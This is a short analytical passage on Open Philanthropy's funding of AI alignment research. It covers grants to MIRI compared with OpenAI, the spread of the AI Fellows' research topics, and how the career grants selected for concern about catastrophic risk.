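Open Philanthropy sometimes funded research it doubted. It says that it gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about the institute's research, and that in 2017 it granted another $3.75 million over three years. This money helped keep a rival approach going, but OpenAI received eight times as much as the 2017 grant, also over three years.

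The AI fellows are better evidence against the charge that Open Philanthropy wanted everyone to work on its own favourite problem. Their research topics ranged from how humans understand language to how neural networks learn, though the range had narrowed by 2022.

Researchers who study varied topics may also hold similar opinions. Open Philanthropy wanted career grant applicants to have thought deeply about catastrophic risks or the long-term future, so someone who considered those risks exaggerated would have struggled to qualify, even with a good research plan. The criticism of narrowness therefore applies more to the career grants than to the early AI Fellowship.

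People in the field still disagree about a great deal. In the comments on Bergal's essay, one person called most current alignment research useless, and another was glad that recent recruiting might send few people to the labs. But nearly everyone in that discussion assumed that advanced AI could be catastrophic, the belief the funder selected for.
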